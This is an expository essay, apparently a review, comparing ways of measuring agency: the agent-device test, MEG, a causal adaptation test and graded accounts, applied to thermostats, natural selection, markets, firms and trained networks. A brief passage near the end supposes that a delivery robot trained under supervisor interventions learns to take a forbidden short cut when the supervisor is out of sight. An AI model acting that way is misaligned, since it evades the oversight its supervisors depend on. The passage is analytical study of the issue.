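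An observer who looks inside a system still needs a frame. The information-processing paper puts "on/off" thermostats in a lower class than "bang bang" thermostats, although engineers commonly use both names for a controller that switches a heater fully on or fully off. A modeller may see a simple reaction to the temperature when describing only the switch, but something more complicated after including the controller's memory of whether the heater was last on.

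Velocity is a counterexample to the objection's further assumption that a relative property can't be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one to the other. Some quantities, such as the speed of light in a vacuum, are the same in every inertial frame.

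The comparison between frames in physics and frames for agency holds only in part. The ¼ and ¾ baseline converts scores from a coarse record into scores from a fine one, and labels change predictably when a modeller leaves out a variable. But no known rule converts between frames in general, and Abel and colleagues leave even the definition of a frame to future work. Physicists also don't have to decide which frames are reasonable before converting between them, whereas an observer of agency has to exclude frames such as one that gives a rock the goal of being recognised as a rock.

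Dennett defended a different kind of objectivity in *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the items, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. The mouse's goal meets this standard. Listing 1,000 of its moves takes 2,000 bits, at two bits for each choice among four. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time, and that the mouse goes there 70 per cent of the time, needs only about 1,360 bits, plus a short description of the code. The saving is 0.64 bits per move, which equals the MEG score of 0.45 nats. For the mouse that moves at random, knowing where the cheese was saves nothing.

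An observer can't create that saving by deciding to see a goal, and anyone can check it by comparing the lengths of the two files. But Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each leaving a different amount unexplained, with no fact about which was right. A saving also doesn't show that the pattern is a goal, since the leaf's drift is just as compressible as the mouse's moves.

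Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's criterion might be developed into a principle for choosing frames, by preferring those with the most predictive or explanatory power. This would rule out attributing a goal to the rock, which adds nothing to the predictions of physics. It would not decide between saying that the mouse likes cheese and saying that it hates cheese and always chooses badly, since both descriptions predict the same moves.

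Some verdicts still hold in any frame that follows Kenton and colleagues' advice on variables and doesn't tailor the goal to the behaviour. However an observer describes the rock and the pipe, the rock won't adapt to a wider pipe. Adding the plumber who chose the rock would reveal an agent, but that agent would include the plumber. People, by contrast, usually change what they do when told that their actions will have different effects, which is why Kenton and colleagues expect their test to classify people reliably. An observer would miss a person's agency only by leaving out everything the person cared about and could affect.

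Other verdicts vary between equally reasonable frames. A system with an actor and a critic can count as one agent or two. The mouse may want the cheese or the square where the cheese usually is, depending on which one the modeller includes. The size of a MEG score means little without the list of possible moves. People are most likely to dispute whether there is an agent at all when the adapting happens outside the object, as with a fire alarm that never changes its own threshold but whose engineer would change it.

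## Graded scores and yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese eight times in ten. An observer might ask how confident to be that the mouse is pursuing the cheese, how closely its behaviour follows that goal, or how much its behaviour would change if its moves had different effects. Confidence, degree and response vary independently, but they are easy to confuse because each can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Watching the mouse for another hour raises the observer's confidence without changing how the mouse behaves. A second mouse might run towards the smell of cheese every time, by reflex, and so follow the goal more closely. If someone then rigs the floor to reverse both mice's moves, the first may learn to turn round while the second keeps running the wrong way.

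### Confidence

The agent-device test measures confidence that a system is an agent. Suppose the agent explanation predicts a system's moves slightly better than the device explanation, by 0.2 nats per step. From even odds, the odds in favour of an agent grow to e^(0.2 × steps). The posterior probability of an agent is 0.73 after 5 steps (odds of 2.7 to 1) and 0.99 after 25 steps (148 to 1), although the system behaves the same way throughout.

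Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. Because the test allows for nothing between an agent and a device, a tiny advantage in prediction turns into near-certainty if the record is long enough. An advantage of 0.001 nats per step would hardly help anyone guess the next move, but it still brings the posterior to 0.99 after 5,000 steps. A posterior near 0.5 means that the record is short or that both explanations predict about equally well, not that the system is half an agent.

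The gain per step is more informative about the system than the posterior is. An observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an agent would need about 35 extra steps to reach the same posterior, but would calculate the same gain per step. The gain is measured against a particular set of devices, though, and it shrinks if the observer thinks of a better device.

### Degree

MEG is closer to a measure of degree. It averages over trajectories, so repeating an experiment doesn't raise the score, though lengthening the task does. A mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 1.9 nats over ten choices, while a mouse that always gets it but chooses only once scores 0.69 nats.

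Dividing by the maximum possible score gives the 80 per cent mouse 0.28 and the perfect mouse 1, however many choices they make. But it penalises a system for choosing at random when the choice doesn't matter. If only one of ten choices affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, a mouse that makes that choice correctly every time and the others at random gets at most 0.1.

Dividing by the score of an optimal policy solves that problem, but the result measures how well the system does what the goal requires instead of how much the goal explains about its behavior. If three of a mouse's four moves lead to the cheese, an optimal mouse scores only 0.29 nats, because success is weak evidence of a goal. After the division it scores 1, the same as a mouse that finds the only route through a maze.

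The result also depends on how the observer specifies the goal. In MacDermott and colleagues' cliff experiment, an agent that made one move in ten at random got 6 per cent of the optimal agent's score when measured against the true reward, but 76 per cent when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function. Even the simplest case has no natural scale. The mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is 0.6 of the way from chance to perfection by its success rate, but 0.28 by its MEG. Both scales rank mice that do better than chance in the same order, so the order is easier to defend than the numbers.

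### Response

The adaptation test gives a yes or no because of how it draws arrows. In the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues, an arrow runs from one variable to another if any two settings of the first lead to different probability distributions for the second, however small the difference.

The mouse on ice always heads right while the cheese is mostly on the right. If the experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that heads left one time in a hundred has changed its policy, so it gets the same arrow as a mouse that always heads left. The correctness theorem doesn't cover a mouse that responds this weakly, because it assumes that agents respond optimally. An optimal mouse switches completely or not at all, so a yes-or-no verdict describes its response fully.

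An exact test can also reject a capable agent over a tiny deviation. To keep a terminal arrow, the mouse must stop responding entirely once a conveyor belt makes its choice irrelevant. Suppose a mouse adapts perfectly when its choice matters, but on the belt it still heads left in one more round per thousand when the cheese is mostly on the left. That difference deletes the arrow, so the algorithm no longer labels the mouse's move a decision. The sluggish mouse passes if it stops responding on the belt, even though it is a much worse learner.

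Nobody could apply the test this exactly, because complete precision would require infinitely many games, as Kenton and colleagues note. If a mouse never headed left before the change and now does so 1 per cent of the time, an experimenter needs about 300 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do so at least once. If the rate instead rises from 10 to 11 per cent, they need nearly 15,000 rounds in each setting for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

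The test can also produce false arrows. With six two-valued variables, each pair needs up to 16 comparisons, and a difference in any of them results in an arrow. At the 5 per cent significance level, two unconnected variables would get an arrow 56 per cent of the time if the comparisons were independent. Lowering the level to 0.3 per cent reduces this to about 5 per cent, but more weak responses are then missed. The experimenter therefore has to decide how small a response to ignore, and a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent" is incomplete without that figure.

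### Grading the adaptation test

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kenton and colleagues' definition but treats agency as a spectrum. Its "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. Each requirement has three levels. The lowest level of adaptation is adjusting to context, as a self-driving car does in bad weather. The middle level is changing one's own parameters, as some robotic grippers do after a failed grasp. The highest is reasoning about how to change, as people do when they give up trial and error and look for a rule. A thermostat doesn't adapt at all, so it falls below the lowest level.

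This scheme grades the kind of adaptation, not the amount. The sluggish mouse and the perfect learner both change their own parameters, so they share a level. It also provides no way to compare two systems when each is high on a requirement where the other is low. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly sets a minimum requirement with degrees above it, and recommends a separate score for each element of agency instead of a single total.

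A numerical version could start with the share of lost success that a mouse recovers. After the cheese moves, a mouse that doesn't adapt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a perfect one 70 per cent. A mouse that heads left 60 per cent of the time succeeds 54 per cent of the time, so it recovers 24 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 60 per cent. The experimenter would repeat this for many interventions, average the results, and subtract any response that remains on the conveyor belt.

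One can also calculate MEG across interventions, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest. If each setting is scored separately, a mouse that always heads right gets the full 0.69 both before the cheese moves, as a perfect seeker, and afterwards, as a perfect avoider. Fitting a single level of success to both settings fixes this. The table gives the results, with the two settings weighted equally.

| How often the mouse switches to heading left | Adaptation test | Lost success recovered | MEG across both settings |
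|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of the time | Yes | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 60% of the time | Yes | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Always | Yes | 1 | 0.69 |

Both graded measures give the sluggish mouse a score close to that of the mouse that never adapts, which seems right. But they require the experimenter to name a goal in advance, which the adaptation test does not, and to choose which interventions to include and how much weight to give each one.

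### The case for gradual agency

MacDermott and colleagues prefer a continuous score to Kenton and colleagues' yes-or-no verdict because it fits the view of agents they take from Dennett. On that view, a goal is worth attributing if it improves predictions. Predictions can be slightly or much better than chance, so having a goal is a matter of degree.

One could object that a graded score measures the strength of the evidence for agency, not the degree of agency. A faint line on a pregnancy test, for example, doesn't mean that someone is partly pregnant. MacDermott and colleagues invite this objection by describing MEG as an amount of evidence.

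Dennett's followers can reply that having a goal just is being predictable in this way, so there is no hidden fact for the score to be evidence of. They can also distinguish the total evidence, which depends on how long someone watches, from the rate at which it builds up, which depends on the mouse and its surroundings. The 80 per cent mouse supplies 0.19 nats per choice however many choices anyone records. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that agency depends on how a system works inside.

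### Accounts with a boundary

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. The system must define itself as an individual, be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by norms of its own. The paper applies these conditions to particular interactions, so a person can be an agent when reaching for a cup but not when trembling. Abel and colleagues later rearranged the three conditions into four.

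| Interaction | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Something can be the active source without supplying the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, and a diver falls just as someone who slips off a cliff does. The bird and the diver are still active sources because they change the conditions of the interaction, the bird by tilting a wing and the diver by jumping.

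The full definition replaces these intuitive terms with a description of how the system is organised. An individual is a network of processes, each of which depends on another, supports another, and would run down if separated from the rest. The system is an agent if it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Living things qualify, but the definition doesn't require life. Tomczyk points this out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* when applying the definition to groups and to people combined with machines. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) goes further and argues that such systems have their own form of causation, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

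Even this boundary is imprecise. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can be stronger or weaker, and "helps maintain" sets no minimum contribution, so a cell whose pump offsets 1 per cent of a leak qualifies just as the sluggish mouse does.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Kagan, Baccetti and colleagues, draws its lines by how a system turns an input I into a response R:

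- Class I systems have no memory. The response is R(t) = α(t) × I(t) plus noise, where the input has no effect on the multiplier α.
- Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule T, so that R(t) = T[I(t)] plus noise.
- Class III systems change their own rule. After each response, the new rule is T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)).

A system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but that isn't enough. Kagan and colleagues simulated an example of each class: a switch that alternates between two multipliers, a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on past voltages), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each an oscillating signal and plotted output against input. The switch produced points on two straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, a sign of memory, while the self-adjusting one traced a loop that drifted. The timing mismatch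 between input and output, sometimes a lag and sometimes a lead, grew in the self-adjusting memristor but stayed the same size in the ordinary one.

These measurements detect real differences between the three devices, but they don't show that Classes II and III differ in kind. Kagan and colleagues count the ordinary memristor's rule as fixed, even though its resistance changes all the time, because the equations governing the resistance stay the same. But the equations governing the other memristor's sensitivity also stay the same, so an observer who counts sensitivity as part of the device's memory will find a fixed rule and put the device in Class II. This illustrates Abel and colleagues' point that what counts as adaptive depends on the frame. Kagan and colleagues also put recurrent neural networks in Class III, although a trained network has fixed weights and a changing internal state,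 much like the ordinary memristor.

### Where the line lies

Water's freezing point is a physical property of water, and its density, hardness and heat content all change abruptly at that temperature. The legal age of adulthood is an equally sharp threshold, but a person's body doesn't change in any particular way on that birthday.

By this standard, the adaptation test's line lies mostly in the definition. The verdict is the only thing that changes abruptly between a mouse that never switches and one that switches 1 per cent of the time. An optimal mouse does abruptly switch from right to left when the probability that the cheese is on the right falls below one half, but this separates two policies of the same agent rather than agents from devices. The line between Classes II and III also lies in the definition, because it moves when an observer relabels a variable.

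Barandiaran and colleagues' first condition, that an agent must maintain itself as an individual, has the strongest case for marking a threshold in the system itself. Suppose each molecule in a self-sustaining network leads, on average, to 1.01 new ones before it breaks down. The network can keep going as long as its raw materials last. If the average is 0.99, it dwindles to almost nothing within a thousand generations. A small change in chemistry can therefore determine whether a lasting individual exists, and an observer would find the same threshold by counting molecules or by measuring energy use. Making that threshold a condition of agency is still a choice about how to use the word "agent". That choice excludes AlphaGo's policy network, which does not maintain itself, no matter how well the goal of winning predicts its moves.

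## Thermostats, natural selection, markets and corporations

To run any of the tests, an observer has to decide what counts as the system's action, what counts as a consequence, and what counts as its policy. These are obvious for a mouse in a passage. They are less obvious for natural selection or a market, which has no body to watch. The verdicts below depend on these choices:

| Case | Action | Consequence | Policy |
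|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switching the heater on or off | The room's temperature | The rule from readings to switching |
| Natural selection | The traits of each newborn | How many offspring each trait leaves | The frequencies of the traits |
| Market | Who trades with whom | The total gains from trade | The rule that turns bids into trades |
| Corporation | Setting a price | Profit | The rule for setting prices |

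### Twenty readings from a thermostat

Suppose an observer watches a thermostat set to 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on after each of ten readings of 19.5 °C and off after each of ten readings of 20.5 °C. The device explanation has two contexts, "too cold" and "too warm". Under the agent-device formula, ten identical responses in one context have a likelihood of 1/11, so the likelihood of all twenty responses under the device explanation is 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121.

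On the agent explanation, the thermostat is trying to keep the room near a set point that the observer doesn't know. Suppose the set point is equally likely to be any of N whole numbers of degrees. Under the right one, twenty correct responses have a likelihood of 1/21. The other candidates add almost nothing to the agent likelihood. For example, an agent aiming for 19 °C would leave the heater off at both readings, so half of the observed responses would be errors. The agent likelihood is therefore about 1/(21N), and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is about 121/(121 + 21N).

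| Candidate set points (N) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.22 |

Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as being on a "knife edge". Here, adding a sixth candidate to the list is enough to change the verdict from agent to device.

The tipping point also depends on the length of the record. After fifty cold readings and fifty warm ones, the device likelihood is 1/2,601 and the agent likelihood is 1/(101N), so the agent explanation has the higher likelihood with up to 25 candidates and the device explanation with 26 or more. A longer record favors the agent explanation because the device model has to learn each context separately.

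The comparison is also slightly unfair to the agent explanation. The contexts "too cold" and "too warm" already contain the set point, so the device explanation starts with the threshold, while the agent explanation has to find it among N candidates. If the device explanation also has to find it, its likelihood falls to 1/(121N), N cancels out, and the probability of an agent is 0.85 for any N. On the other hand, a device that follows the rule "on when cold, off when warm", with a single error rate for both, would predict the responses exactly as well as the goal does. All these set-ups are reasonable, so the test gives no stable verdict on the thermostat. That seems right for a system whose goal and rule lead to the same action at every reading.

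Each of the thermostat's responses is the only best one for the goal, so MEG gives it the full score of 0.69 nats per reading. An observer can also read its two states as beliefs, with "on" standing for certainty that the room is too cold. Neither result shows which goal to attribute to the thermostat. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of keeping it at 20 °C. An observer would have to turn the dial to find out whether the thermostat follows its owner's setting.

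### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues test the thermostat for adaptation by imagining that the heater is changed so that it cools the room. When the temperature drops below 20 °C, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat's rule doesn't change, so it isn't an agent by this test. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it to switch the other way. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat trained neural networks the same way, counting training as the creation process. They admit that having to consider a system's origin may seem inconvenient, but they think it gives a useful insight, which is that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

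The designers' purpose explains why the heater comes on when the room is cold instead of when it is warm, which the bare rule leaves unexplained. No similar purpose explains the size of a rock that happens to block a pipe.

However, the purpose belongs to the designers. The thermostat and its designers pass the test, but so do a rock and the plumber who chose it, and a hammer and its toolmaker. Counting the creation process therefore separates things someone chose for a purpose from things nobody chose, and it groups thermostats with hammers.

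Counting the designers as part of the system also changes the experiment. Someone who wired a heater backwards this afternoon needs to know what the thermostat will do tonight, and it will keep cooling an already cold house. To see any adaptation, the experimenter would have to tell the designers about the wiring before they finished the design. "The thermostat doesn't adapt" and "the thermostat with its designers adapts" are both true because they describe different systems over different periods. The distinction is less sharp for a thermostat whose manufacturer still sends it software updates. If the manufacturer would correct the program within a week, the thermostat and its manufacturer respond as one system on a timescale of months.

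An observer who adds the designers to find an agent that wants a warm room may find one with a different goal. Suppose the designers work for a company that wants to make money, and that buyers want warm rooms. The company will respond to changes in how heaters work only because those changes affect sales. If an experimenter guarantees the company the same income whatever its thermostats do, it has no reason to keep responding. By the test's criterion, the company's final goal is then profit, and room temperature is only a means.

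There is also no obvious place to stop, because the designers learned their trade from other people, and natural selection shaped all their brains.

### Natural selection as a learner

Living things often resemble thermostats. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha discusses the spines that protect a cactus from grazing animals. Wilson explains in a review of the book that biologists can treat the cactus as an agent that wants to survive and the spines as its strategy. But if the grazing animals die out, the cactus keeps its spines. Its descendants may lose them over many generations, because plants that put no resources into spines leave more offspring. The population adapts even though the individual plant doesn't, and it does so without a designer who knows about the change.

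Suppose the moths in a wood are either dark or pale. When soot blackens the trees, birds find the pale moths more easily, and a dark moth leaves on average 1.1 offspring for every one that a pale moth leaves. The ratio of dark to pale moths grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, dark moths reach 50 per cent after about 48 generations and 99 per cent after about 96. If the air clears and pale moths gain the same advantage, the frequencies return at the same pace.

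If the frequencies are the policy, this population passes the adaptation test, because changing how colour affects survival changes them. If the experimenter removes the birds, so that colour no longer affects survival, the frequencies stop responding to soot and change only by random drift. The labelling algorithm would therefore mark a newborn's colour as a decision and the number of offspring as a utility.

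A test that counts the mouse on ice as an agent can't exclude natural selection just because selection responds only to past consequences, since the mouse also learned only from rounds it had already played.

A stricter test could check whether a system can prepare for a change announced in advance. A firm that hears in May that demand will fall in June can have a new price ready by June 1. A moth population can't respond until the soot has affected which moths survive. But a mouse that learns only by trial and error can't respond to an announcement either, so requiring foresight would exclude the mouse along with natural selection.

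Okasha separates two kinds of "agential thinking". One treats the products of evolution, usually organisms, as agents. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent, as Darwin did when he described it as scrutinising the world daily and hourly. In the Big Biology podcast episode *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha calls the first kind justifiable in certain cases and the second generally bad. Selection has no foresight, and describing it as an agent encourages people to think that it always improves a population until the best variant takes over. That is true only in restrictive models, such as those in which a trait's success doesn't depend on how common it is.

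A simple case shows how the idea fails. Suppose that animals meet at random and normally leave 10 offspring each. A helpful variant gives up one of its own offspring to give a neighbour three more, so in a population of helpers every animal leaves 12. But an unhelpful animal always leaves one more offspring than a helpful animal with the same neighbours, so the unhelpful variant takes over and every animal leaves 10. If an experimenter raises the benefit to the neighbour from 3 to 30, animals in a population of helpers would leave 39 offspring each, but the helpers still die out. If helpers instead gain one offspring by helping, rather than losing one, they spread.

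Selection therefore depends on how well a variant does compared with its rivals, not on the population's average. If an observer proposes "maximise the population's average number of offspring" as the goal, the population will move steadily away from it. The adaptation test still finds an agent, but with a goal that nobody would choose for the population.

Peter Godfrey-Smith has called agential thinking a trap that tends to mislead people about the foundations of evolution. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, recounts Dennett's reply that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of biologists whom it had misled. The belief that selection always raises average fitness would be a good candidate for such an example, although Okasha thinks that experts know better and that the mistake is common mainly among people who know only a little about evolution. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) agrees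 that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, but notes that Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

The agent-device test supports Okasha here. The rule "multiply the ratio by 1.1" predicts all 96 generations, whereas an agent that wanted as many offspring as possible would have produced only dark moths from the beginning. MEG gives different scores at different times. If each newborn's colour counts as a choice, the score is 0.64 nats when 1 per cent of the moths are dark, because the population seems to be avoiding success. The score falls to zero at 50 per cent and returns to 0.64 at 99 per cent.

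The frequencies can also be read as beliefs. Selection multiplies each trait's share by its relative success and rescales the total, just as Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood and rescales. Suppose each generation experiences either a sooty or a clean year, and the favoured colour always has the same 10 per cent advantage. In a very large population, an observer can read the share of dark moths as the degree of belief that about 52 per cent of years are sooty, rather than 48. The share matches the Bayesian calculation exactly, although nothing in the wood represents a year.

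### When an organism has one goal

Okasha's defence of treating organisms as agents depends on what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Some flowering plants lack this unity. They grow the organs that normally make pollen, but a gene in their mitochondria stops the pollen from forming. Plants pass on mitochondria only through the female line, so pollen doesn't help that gene spread. Okasha told Big Biology that this makes it hard to say whether the plant is trying to fertilise itself.

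Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so it isn't clear how much conflict a plant can contain before an observer should attribute goals to its genes instead. The adaptation test can at least reveal the conflict. If an experimenter made mitochondria travel in pollen as well, selection would no longer favour a gene for blocking pollen.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the biologist Gardner (2019) objects that all this matters less than Okasha thinks. Gardner argues that a concept's usefulness justifies it, and that biologists treat organisms as agents because doing so yields predictions they can check. They can't calculate the best value of a trait without specifying whose goal it serves. Calculating that value doesn't commit them to the view that real organisms reach it, just as a physicist can treat a planet as a point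 without believing that planets have no size.

Gardner also believes that theory identifies the agent. He thinks a 1930 theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher shows that the agent is the individual organism and that its goal is to maximise its fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher, and Veit agrees with Okasha. According to Wilson's account of Okasha's book, Okasha finds no general theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to justify the assumption case by case. Gardner could accept much of this, since he also counts a failed prediction as evidence against an attributed goal.

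### Markets with random traders

A market can reach a result that looks planned. Suppose two buyers value an item at £10 and £6, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of £4 and £8. If the £10 buyer trades with the £4 seller and the other two don't trade, the total gain is £6, the most that any set of trades can achieve. Economists define a market's efficiency as the share of the possible gains that it achieves.

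Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, investigated how much of a market's efficiency comes from traders who try to make a profit. They replaced people with programs that had no memory or aim and that bid and asked at random, at prices between 1 and 200. In one version, a budget rule stopped buyers from bidding more than an item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. With this rule, the programs achieved nearly 99 per cent of the possible gains on average, compared with about 98 per cent for human traders in the same markets. Without it, they averaged below 80 per cent.

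The market with two buyers and two sellers shows why the rule matters. Suppose randomly chosen buyers and sellers meet repeatedly in pairs, each names a random price between £0 and £12, and they trade if the bid is at least the asking price. Without budgets, everyone eventually trades, including people who lose money by it. The total gain is always £4, an efficiency of 67 per cent.

With budgets, the £10 buyer and the £4 seller have the widest range of prices acceptable to both, so they trade first 71 per cent of the time. The remaining two then can't agree on a price, and the total gain is £6. If a different pair trades first, the total gain is £4. The average efficiency is 90 per cent, although nobody has tried to achieve it.

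MEG doesn't detect that absence. There are four possible first trades, and only one leads to the highest total gains. That trade happens 71 per cent of the time, so the market scores 0.47 nats out of 1.39 for the goal of maximising total gains, slightly more than the mouse that chooses correctly among four moves 70 per cent of the time. The agent-device test can do better if the observer includes the rule about random bids among the devices. That rule predicts the first trade better than the goal does, by 0.12 nats, because it also predicts which of the inefficient trades are more likely. After 50 repetitions, the odds in favour of a device are about 375 to 1.

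The adaptation test gives the same answer for the traders. If an item's value to a buyer drops from £10 to £7, the buyer stops bidding above £7. The budget rule would lower this limit even if bids had no effect on who got the item, so the change is not a response to the consequences of bidding. The same is true of the changes in the sluice gate with corroding hinges.

The whole market fails the test if the proposed goal is the total gain to everyone. Suppose the £4 seller's workshop starts producing smoke that does £7 of damage to a neighbour. A trade between this seller and the £10 buyer now makes people £1 worse off in total, but the random traders carry on as before. A £7 tax on the sale would stop them, because it would count against their budgets. Human traders could reason about the tax and look for ways to avoid it, so a market full of people contains many agents, but this doesn't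 show that the market is itself an agent. An efficient outcome is evidence about the rules of trading and need not show that anything pursues efficiency.

### One firm or several people

A firm that cuts its price when its customers become more sensitive to price is one of the clearest cases for the adaptation test. A rule that sets prices by demand alone could produce the same cut, so the observer should vary something else. Suppose the firm faces the original demand, 100 − 10P items a day, but each item now costs £2 to make. The most profitable price rises from £5 to £6. A firm that follows the demand rule stays at £5, while a firm that seeks profit moves to £6. A record of the firm adjusting its price to varied taxes, costs and competitors favours the agent explanation, as the winding route through the maze did.

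To test whether a firm changes its prices with demand for the sake of profit, an experimenter could guarantee it a fixed profit whatever it charged. If the firm kept changing its prices, it might be pursuing something else, such as sales, or its staff might be following a habit.

None of this settles whether the agent is the firm or the people in it. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, argue that some groups are agents in their own right. For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act on both. A group can meet these conditions, but it can't always do so by taking a majority vote on each issue. Suppose that three directors agree to cut the price only if demand has fallen and a lower price would raise profit:

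| | Demand has fallen | A lower price would raise profit | Cut the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director is consistent, but by majority vote the board accepts both reasons for a cut and rejects the cut. List and Pettit prove that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it allows every consistent combination of individual opinions, treats members equally, and decides each issue by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that issue.

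A board can avoid this problem by voting only on the reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows. This firm would then cut its price even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Someone who knew only what each director thought about the price would predict the wrong decision. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group's attitudes as real, though they accept that those attitudes depend entirely on what the members think and do.

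However, the directors may vote strategically. If the second director wants to prevent the cut, he can vote that demand hasn't fallen. The majority then rejects one of the reasons for the cut, and the price stays the same. An observer who models the firm as a single agent would see a mistaken belief about demand, while one who models the three directors separately would see that the second director voted to keep the price the same.

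Describing a group as one agent or as several can be correct for some purposes. By Jørgensen and colleagues' standard for coarse models, three directors who want only profit and share what they know can validly be described as one profit-seeker, because it responds to customers in the same way. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm also merges agents with a shared utility. In biology, Gardner argues that when the members of a group are genetically identical, the individual and the group have the same optimum, so both approaches make the same predictions. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can count as an agent itself or as part of the body's response to infection.

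Describing a corporation as a single agent fails when an intervention makes its members' interests diverge. Suppose the owners start paying the manager who sets prices a fee for each item sold. The manager earns most by giving the product away, so the firm hands out 100 items a day and earns nothing. A model of the firm as one profit-seeker can't explain this, because customers and costs haven't changed and the model has no variable for the manager's pay. If the owners notice and change the contract, the firm may again look like a single profit-seeker over a period of months. A corporation can therefore be a single agent in its dealings with customers even though its dealings with its own staff involve several agents.

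### Where the verdicts differ

| Case | Agent-device test | MEG | Adaptation test | Belief interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Either, depending on the candidates | 0.69 nats per reading, the maximum | No, but yes with its designers | Certainty that the room is too cold or too warm |
| Natural selection | Device | From 0 to 0.64 nats per birth | Yes, for success relative to rivals | Yes, in a very large population |
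| Market with random traders | Device | 0.47 nats out of 1.39 | No | Only a trivial one, since traders remember nothing |
| Profit-seeking corporation | Agent, if conditions vary enough | High, if its prices are close to the best | Yes | Only if its forecasts follow Bayes' rule |

The thermostat gets the highest possible MEG score but fails the adaptation test. MEG scores its behaviour with its existing heater, while the adaptation test is run with a different one. The random traders score well on MEG but badly on the agent-device test, because only the agent-device test compares the goal with a rule about how the traders bid.

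The more basic reason the tests disagree about natural selection is that only the agent-device test considers how consequences change the policy. The adaptation test checks whether they change it, and they do. In the agent-device test, the observer can use the rule for those changes to make predictions, and once that rule is among the devices, assuming a goal doesn't improve the predictions. Likewise, if a psychologist worked out exactly how each success or failure altered the next choice of the mouse on ice, the agent-device test would start to classify the mouse as a device, while the adaptation test would still classify it as an agent.

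## Running the causal test on a trained neural network

Developers usually freeze a network's weights before deploying it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent but that the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

The mouse on ice shows why. Suppose a developer trains a small network to play the mouse, with the cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time. The network learns to head right and gets the cheese in 70 per cent of rounds. The developer then freezes the weights and puts the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time. The network keeps heading right, and its success rate falls to 30 per cent and stays there. If the developer makes the same change before training instead, the network learns to head left and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The consequences of heading left or right affect the policy only through training, so an experimenter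 will find adaptation only by counting training as part of the system, as with the thermostat and its designers.

A developer who examines only the frozen network can therefore miss adaptation that happened during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a person can override a learning system's actions, the best policy generally depends on how the overrides work. Suppose a supervisor stops a hospital delivery robot whenever it takes a short cut through a ward. If those stops happen during training, training will favour routes that avoid them, which might mean going the long way round or using the short cut when the supervisor is out of sight. Once the weights are frozen, the policy stays the same even if the supervisor's habits change, so a test of the robot alone would not show that training had adapted the policy to her.

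### Adapting without new weights

The words "in general" allow for exceptions, such as a network with a memory, which can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. Suppose the developer trains such a network over many sessions of 50 rounds, moving the cheese to a new side at the start of each session. The best strategy it can learn is to try a side, keep count of the results, and settle on the side that yields cheese. After training, the frozen network will head left by the end of one session and right by the end of another. Its policy adapts if a round is a single move, but if a round is a whole session, the network has one unchanging policy, which includes the counting.

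Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to a change they have only read about. MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's hierarchy of creatures, which rises from those that adapt by evolution to those that adapt by experience, by planning, and by learning from others. They place language models at the highest level, partly because a user can teach them things in the prompt.

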